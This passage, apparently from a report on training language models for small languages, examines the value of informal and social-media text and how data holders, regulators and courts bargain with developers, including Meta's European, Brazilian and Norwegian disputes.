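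Machine-written posts are a newer problem. The tweets used to train MARBERT, NaijaXLM-T and AfroXLMR-Social all date from July 2023 or earlier, most from before chatbots became popular. If chatbots write a larger share of posts now, a model would learn less about how people write from the same number of recent posts than these experiments suggest.

Posts also contain personal data that is hard to remove. Belay and colleagues anonymised usernames and email addresses, and Tonneau and colleagues replaced usernames in the tweets they released, but neither step hides the identity of anyone a post mentions by name. Abdul-Mageed and colleagues did not share their collection of tweets, because users might later delete some of them or make them private. They did release MARBERT, the model they trained on the tweets, and deleting a tweet does not remove what the model learned from it.

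The people who post on social media, and the languages they post in, are not representative of a region. Hausa has about 77 million speakers, many of them in northern Nigeria, but only 1% of the Nigerian tweets are in Hausa. Many Hausa speakers may tweet in English. A model trained on the tweets might learn Nigerian English well, but it would have little Hausa to learn from.

Topics also differ by platform. In *CultureBank*, 39% of the descriptions from Reddit are about cultural exchange, community or identity, compared with 12% of those from TikTok, which has more about etiquette and food. The results of the experiments on tweets may therefore not apply to other networks. None of the experiments isolates posts from Facebook or Instagram, the ones Meta asked for, and people may write differently to friends on Facebook than to strangers on X.

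### Other sources of informal text

Open forums and wikis contain slang along with explanations of it. Zhao and colleagues found that good definitions of Chinese slang were concentrated on a few volunteer-run sites, such as Moegirlpedia, an encyclopedia of internet culture. A page that explains an expression may teach a model more than several posts that use it. But most of the sites the researchers used license their content for research and forbid commercial use, so a company would need permission.

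News covers some of the same vocabulary, but later. *KoNeoBench* (2026) took its new Korean words from online news, and warns that expressions from particular communities may be missing until journalists write about them. In *KoAGE*, 31% of the words came from online sources and were missing from the academic studies and official reports the researchers used as references.

Subtitles and transcribed speech are closer to conversation. Kim and colleagues used recorded dialogue, messenger chats, comments, community posts and the captions of 760 popular YouTube videos. Transcripts can preserve dialect words and everyday subjects, but they contain no emoticons or playful spelling, and subtitlers often tidy up what people say. Subtitles of foreign films also have the drawbacks of other translated text. Broadcasters could license transcripts of talk shows and phone-ins, which would supply informal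 speech without using anyone's private messages.

Developers can also pay people to write, record or label the data they need. Tonneau and colleagues paid four Nigerians $12 an hour to label about 36,000 tweets, and three people judged each tweet. Paying speakers to donate chats or hold recorded conversations would cost more per word than collecting posts, but developers could ask for consent and choose people from every region and age group.

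A word list may be enough to fill some gaps. Luxembourgish borrows many words from French and German, and software can mistake them for errors. *Do LLMs Know What Luxembourgish Borrows?* (2026) found that three large multilingual models identified these loanwords substantially better when the prompt included information from a lexicon. Speakers could compile similar lists of slang and dialect spellings, and update them far more often than a developer can retrain a model.

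## What the evidence means for bargaining over data

A data holder's leverage in a negotiation depends on how much worse off the developer would be without a deal. Meta told Europeans that its models needed their posts, and Norwegian rights holders asked their government to pay for the use of their works. The text may well have been useful in both cases, but its usefulness alone does not determine the holders' leverage.

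### What a refusal costs the developer

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer would earn €50 million from an assistant for a small country if it trained the assistant on a publisher's archive, and €10 million if it used no text in the language. The publisher might say that its archive is worth the €40 million difference. But the developer could instead spend €3 million on radio transcripts and a rival publisher's newspapers, and earn €48 million.

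highest price = earnings with the deal − (earnings with the best alternative − cost of the alternative)

The developer will therefore pay at most 50 − (48 − 3), or €5 million. The publisher also has a minimum price, because an assistant that summarises the news may take away paying readers. If the publisher expects to lose more than €5 million that way, no price suits both sides.

Sometimes the developer's best alternative to a deal is to use the text without asking. If the text is on the open web and the law allows training on it, the holder can't charge for it, even if nothing could replace it. Courts and regulators can therefore change the price of a text even when its usefulness stays the same.

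The scaling law offers a rough way to compare refusals. In this illustration, a developer has 10 billion tokens of posts in a language as well as other native text, and β is 0.3. Losing the posts multiplies the data term, the part of the loss that comes from limited text, by

(tokens with the posts / tokens without them)^0.3.

If the developer has 20 billion other tokens, losing all the posts raises the data term by 13%, because (30/20)^0.3 is about 1.13. With 200 billion other tokens, the factor is (210/200)^0.3, a rise of 1.5%. The table also shows the effect of losing only some of the posts.

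| Share of the posts lost | 20 billion other tokens | 200 billion other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.0% | +0.1% |
| 50% | +5.6% | +0.7% |
| 90% | +11% | +1.3% |
| 100% | +13% | +1.5% |

Both columns cover the same posts, but losing all of them matters almost nine times as much where other text is scarce. Holders of text in a small language therefore have more leverage per word. They may not get a higher price, though, because the developer expects to earn less from a small language.

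Even the 13% may be too high, because the developer can train on the remaining text again. If it plans to train on 120 billion tokens, it will make four passes over 30 billion tokens with the posts, or six passes over 20 billion without them. These count as about 112 billion and 106 billion fresh tokens under the formula for effective data with λ = 1/16, so losing the posts raises the data term by only 1.7%.

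A source can also be worth much more than its effect on average loss suggests. If 10 million of the 30 billion tokens are transcripts of dialect radio, losing them raises the data term by about 0.01%. But if no other source contains the dialect, or the local facts that callers mention, the model may not learn them at all. The station could then have more leverage than a newspaper group with a hundred times as much text about events that every other paper covers. To prove the transcripts' value, the station would need a test of the dialect and a developer willing to train a model with and without them.

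### Meta's use of European posts

Meta already held Europeans' posts, so it did not have to buy them. Its users' leverage came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. One basis is consent. Another is "legitimate interest", which lets a company use the data without asking but gives people a right to object. Meta chose legitimate interest, which Fratta called the best balance for training at the necessary scale.

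According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta told the Irish regulator of its plans in March 2024 and paused them that June after the regulator raised concerns. The regulator then asked its European counterparts for a joint opinion, which set out general criteria in December. Meta revised its plans and accepted several recommendations. It gave users longer notice and an easier objection form, told them how to make all their old posts private, and updated its measures for removing identifying details. Training began on 27 May 2025. The regulator also required Meta to report that October on how well the safeguards worked.

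The regulator obtained nearly a year's delay and better safeguards, but it did not make Meta ask for consent. Meta also launched its assistant in Europe during the delay, so the assistant was evidently good enough to release without the posts.

On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected an application by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, for an injunction to stop the training. Legitimate interest applies only if using the data is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh the company's interest. "Necessary" means that no less intrusive alternative would be equally suitable, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The court accepted that Meta had examined alternatives such as synthetic data and found them less suitable. Freshfields' more enthusiastic briefing, *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025), reports that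 the court considered broad European datasets essential for models that fit the region's languages and cultures.

The necessity test resembles the bargaining question because both depend on what Meta could use instead. But if "equally suitable" means just as good, a slightly worse alternative does not count. In the example with 200 billion other tokens, a court could find the posts necessary even though losing them raises the data term by only 1.5%. To show that the posts are unnecessary, a user would have to prove that replacing them makes no difference, and only Meta can run that experiment on its own models.

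In *AI hot mess*, the law professor Pesch (2025) criticises the court for relying on informal statements by a Meta product director, and doubts that anyone, including Meta, knew whether the posts would substantially improve its models. Two people who attended the hearing, one from the plaintiff's side, told Pesch that the judges had suggested delaying the training or starting with one platform. Meta reportedly said that using only one platform was impossible. Starting with one platform would have made it possible to measure what the other platform's posts added.

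The consumer organisation also relied on the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from their different services. The court held that the rule applies only when a platform links data about the same person, and that Meta was putting unlinked data from Facebook and Instagram into one training set. Pesch argues that the law is meant to stop dominant companies from using accumulated data to keep out competitors, which could include using the data to train AI. This objection is stronger if the posts do improve a model, because rivals cannot collect the same data from their own users.

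The Cologne court ruled after only a summary review, as is usual for an injunction. In August 2025, another German court dismissed a Dutch foundation's application because the case was not urgent enough, so that ruling did not settle the question either.

Users have the most leverage before training starts. The Hamburg regulator, Datenschutz Hamburg, warned in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that nobody can remove the influence of training data from a finished model with current technology. A later objection affects only future training. Norway's consumer council, Forbrukerrådet (2025), complained that Meta had treated 27 May as a deadline although the GDPR lets people object at any time. Users do keep that right after 27 May, but objecting late achieves much less.

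### Whether a consenting minority would be enough

noyb argued that Meta should ask for consent, and that it could learn Europe's languages from the 10% or more of users who would agree. The illustration gives this only partial support. With 20 billion other tokens, keeping a tenth of the posts reduces the rise in the data term from 13% to 11%, so most of the benefit is gone. With 200 billion, Meta loses little whether it keeps a tenth of the posts or none. French and German are probably closer to the second case, and Maltese to the first.

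For some abilities, a tenth of the data may be enough. In the experiment on hate speech in Nigeria, a small sample of local tweets helped almost as much as a collection eleven times as large. Such abilities might need some informal text from the region, but they might stop improving with more data long before the average loss does.

It is also uncertain how many people would agree. In a Gallup survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, commissioned by noyb (2025), only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI. More might agree if Meta explained the safeguards clearly, as noyb expects. Even 7% of Meta's EU users, whom noyb estimates at 274 million or more, would be about 19 million people. But 10% of men and 4% of women were in favour. If equal numbers of men and women use Meta's services, about seven in ten of those who agreed would be men, so a model would learn slang and humour from an unrepresentative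 sample.

noyb had another source of leverage, which did not depend on how useful the posts were. It calculated that damages of €500 for each of the 274 million users would come to €137 billion. If Meta thought there was even a 1% chance of having to pay that, the expected cost would be €1.37 billion, which could outweigh a modest improvement in its European models. The Cologne ruling presumably made the threat less credible.

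Brazil's dispute with Meta was shorter but ended in much the same way. In July 2024, the country's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilians' personal data, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it failed to comply. The ANPD was concerned about the use of children's data, how poorly Meta had informed users, and how hard it was for them to object. Meta said the order would hold back innovation and switched off its generative AI features in Brazil. At the end of August, the ANPD lifted the order after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the objection form and leave out the data of people under 18.

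In both places, the authorities could hurt Meta by delaying its plans, and they used this leverage to obtain safeguards. Neither had to estimate how much local posts improve a model. Meta agreed to clearer notices and an easier objection process in both places, which probably reduced the data it could use far less than a consent requirement would have.

### Meta's terms for business accounts

In October 2026, Meta announced terms that would have let it collect content from the websites of companies with business accounts. The terms were to take effect on 30 October. *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) describes how Meta retreated. On 16 October, a day after the first news report, Meta deleted the word "train" from the terms and limited its use of the content to "advertising and business products". It then postponed the terms to 20 November and promised to consult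 publishers.

These terms applied to business websites, so they were separate from Meta's training on users' posts, although many artists and small firms with business accounts objected too. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) describes two Instagram users who objected to Meta's use of their information and received approval by email. The right to object protects individuals' personal data, so a newspaper company can't use it to keep its articles out of a model.

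Each publisher was in a weak position because it needed Meta. A newspaper that rejected the terms would presumably have lost its business account, along with advertising and some of its readers. In a bargain like this, Meta can get valuable text while giving little in return if leaving Facebook would hurt the publisher more than handing over the text.

Ten Norwegian media companies took joint legal action to stop Meta from using their content. They included Schibsted, NRK and TV 2, and they feared that Meta would take even journalism behind paywalls, according to Colliander's *Schibsted och NRK drar Meta inför rätta* (2026). Their trade association, MBL, coordinated the case. MBL's head argued that Meta was using media companies' investments to develop services that compete with them, as quoted in Digital Journal's *Norway media take legal action to block Meta from using content* (2026).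 The Oslo District Court ruled in the companies' favour on 28 October, according to MBL's *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026).

A Brazilian court also temporarily blocked the terms, and Britain's competition authority began investigating whether Meta was abusing a dominant position. Meta paused the terms indefinitely on 5 November. The publishers had stopped Meta from extending its rights, but the older advertising terms remain in force. Southern (2026) reports in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* that those terms already let Meta crawl advertisers' websites, including for AI training.

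### Governments that share, pay or set the price

Estonia took the opposite approach and shared its national corpus with Meta. The corpus contains a few billion words of Estonian, including newspapers and many web pages. A government in this position may care less about income than about whether its citizens can use the best models in their own language. It also has limited leverage over price, since Meta could collect many of the same web pages itself.

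The case against free sharing is that journalists and authors wrote much of such a corpus, and a government that gives it away weakens their position in later negotiations. The government can also lose the chance to ask for something in return. For example, a developer could agree to train a small model without the corpus and publish how it compares with one trained on the corpus on Estonian facts and grammar. This would cost little compared with training a commercial model, and the results would show other small countries how much their own text improves a model.

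Norway's government pays publishers so that the National Library can train models on their newspapers. Both the publishers and the library can cite the Mímir experiment in bargaining, because copyrighted text helped models trained from scratch but had a small and mixed effect on models that started from Mistral. The library now builds on a foreign model too, which suggests that the library would lose fairly little without a deal.

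The payment may still be reasonable, because the library gets text with a known origin and clear permission, and the money supports publishers who produce new Norwegian text. The rule that newspaper text must be at least a year old probably lowers the publishers' minimum price, because a model trained only on old news competes less with today's paper.

In December 2025, a committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a mandatory licence for AI training. Developers could use any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and rights holders could not refuse. In return, developers would pay royalties from their revenue through a central body. Supporters argue that developers could not realistically negotiate with every rights holder and that small creators would otherwise receive nothing. The industry association Nasscom dissented, preferring a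 copyright exception for data mining that would let rights holders opt out.

Under such a licence, the royalty rate would no longer depend on what a developer loses by doing without a particular work. That would help the owner of an ordinary news site, whose articles a developer could easily replace. It could hurt the owner of the only large archive in a small language, who might have got more by threatening to withhold it. It would not help people who don't want their work in a model at any price. To reward scarce text, the central body would need to pay more for it, perhaps according to how much it improves models on tests in its language.

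### Licences that communities control

In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, ran a campaign to collect recordings for building Māori speech recognition. Volunteers recorded about 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. The broadcaster later turned down an offer to buy its data. Its Kaitiakitanga licence treats it as a guardian of the recordings rather than their owner, and allows uses that benefit Māori.

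A collection like this can give a community considerable leverage, because few others have carefully labelled speech in the language. But the community controls only its own copies. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, on web audio that included more than 1,000 hours labelled as Māori. The labels may have been poor and the recordings less useful, but OpenAI could use them without an agreement with Te Hiku.

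The Nwulite Obodo licence, which legal researchers at the University of Pretoria developed for African data, sets different conditions depending on the user's country. Users in developing countries, including start-ups that could not afford a fee, can use a dataset much as they would under an ordinary open licence. Users from richer countries have to negotiate benefits for the communities behind the data. The companies with the most computing power can often profit most from open data, and the licence avoids this problem.

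Both licences work best for data that the community has not yet published elsewhere. They are hard to enforce, since most large developers disclose too little about their training data for anyone to check compliance. A strict licence can also backfire if the data is useful but replaceable, because the developer may use worse text from the web or leave the language out. The speakers then get a worse model and no payment. Some communities will accept that risk because they care more about deciding who uses their language and on what terms.

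### Selling together and withholding together

Pooling can give sellers more leverage than they have separately. Suppose ten newspaper groups each hold 1 billion tokens and the developer has 20 billion other native tokens. The data term rises by 1.0% if one group refuses and by 13% if all ten do, which is more than ten times as much.

The difference is much larger for facts. When ten papers report the same election, a developer can lose any one of them without losing the result. If it loses all ten, the model may have no source for the result. Each publisher may therefore add almost nothing on its own, even though together they add a lot. This may be why the National Library of Norway saw no clear drop in performance when some newspapers withdrew.

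For the same reason, each member of a pool can gain by breaking away, which makes the pool hard to hold together. If nine groups refuse to sell, the tenth group's text lowers the data term by 1.5%, compared with 1.0% when all the others have already sold. For facts that only newspapers report, the tenth group may be able to supply nearly everything the developer needs. Competition law may also stop rivals from agreeing on a price, unless they sell through a collecting society or another body that the law permits.

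Ordinary users can act together too. The computer scientist Nicholas Vincent and colleagues use the term "data leverage" for the power people have over companies that depend on their data, and they describe three ways to use it. People can withhold or delete their data (a data strike), supply misleading data (data poisoning), or give their data to a competitor they prefer (conscious data contribution).

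The illustration suggests that a small strike achieves little. If a tenth of users remove their posts before training, the data term rises by 1.0% at most, and each further participant has slightly more effect than the one before. A strike also has to last, because a company can keep using models it has already trained. A strike would most harm a model's ability to handle new slang, because a company needs a steady supply of recent posts to keep the model current.

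Giving data to a small competitor can have a much larger effect. If the same tenth of users give their billion tokens to a developer that has only a billion tokens of native text, they double its text and lower its data term by 19%. The developer might be a university or a national library, and it could obtain consent from every contributor. Poisoning is harder to justify, because it can also harm people who rely on the model and had no part in the dispute.

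### Terms other than money

Data holders usually know less than developers about what their text is worth. A publisher can ask the developer to train two small models, one with the publisher's archive and one with other native text in its place, and compare them. The two sides could agree beforehand which abilities to test and tie part of the payment to the results. If the developer refuses to test the archive but insists that it is indispensable, the publisher has reason to question either the refusal or the claim.

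Speakers of a language can also ask a developer to test its models on local questions in exchange for their text. The speakers would write the questions and keep them private so that the developer could not train on them, and the developer would publish a score for every new model. Writing a thousand good questions about dialect, customs and local services costs far less than producing a pretraining corpus. Speakers could also see from the scores whether a later model had become worse in their language, which a single payment for data would not let them do.

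Another possible condition is that the developer release the finished model openly. Local universities and companies could then adapt it even if the developer lost interest in the region. This is especially valuable to a small language community that can't afford to train its own model. But an open release is nearly impossible to take back, as noyb pointed out about Llama, so it suits models trained on licensed archives better than models trained on personal posts.

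A publisher keeps more leverage by licensing its archive for search than for training. With a search license, it can charge for each use or cut off access if the developer breaks the agreement, whereas a developer that has trained on the archive keeps most of the benefit after the contract ends. Since search often works well for local facts, a publisher could license its current articles for search and a smaller, older selection for training in grammar and style.

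### Consent and ownership

Some people think the usefulness of their text should not decide who may use it. One person's posts make practically no difference to a model trained on posts from hundreds of millions of users. If the right to refuse depended on how much each person's posts improved the model, no individual would have it, even though together they supply all the posts. Someone who wrote about an illness years ago may have good reasons to keep that post out of a model, and those reasons are just as good if the model would learn nothing from it.

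Under data protection law, people can refuse for any reason if a company relies on their consent. If it relies on legitimate interest instead, it matters whether the company needs their posts, so evidence about alternatives is relevant. The Cologne court accepted legitimate interest, partly because users had a right to object. Pesch replies that this right does not protect everyone, because a person who appears in a public post by a friend or an institution may have no effective way to object to its use.

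The GDPR also gives extra protection to information about matters such as health, religion and politics. According to Freshfields, the court held that users who publish such information about themselves have made it public, and that people mentioned by others have to ask to have the information removed. Pesch thinks the court misread the law. The court and Pesch disagree about who should have to protect the information, and measuring how well a model handles Danish or German would not settle that.

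On the other side, Freshfields argues that a blanket ban on personal data in training sets would make AI training in Europe virtually impossible. This is a serious concern for general web text, which contains names and personal details almost everywhere. It is a less convincing argument against asking Meta's users for consent, because Meta had already released an assistant in Europe that wasn't trained on their posts. Requiring consent could still disadvantage small languages, but a legislature might accept that, much as it accepts that copyright makes books more expensive to use.

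Publishers and communities that own data can also refuse a use regardless of how much the data would improve a model. A newspaper can refuse to license an article that adds nothing measurable, and Te Hiku can refuse a use that would improve speech recognition but that Māori do not want. Owners can use evidence about marginal value to estimate how much they are likely to be offered, but that evidence doesn't determine whether they should accept.
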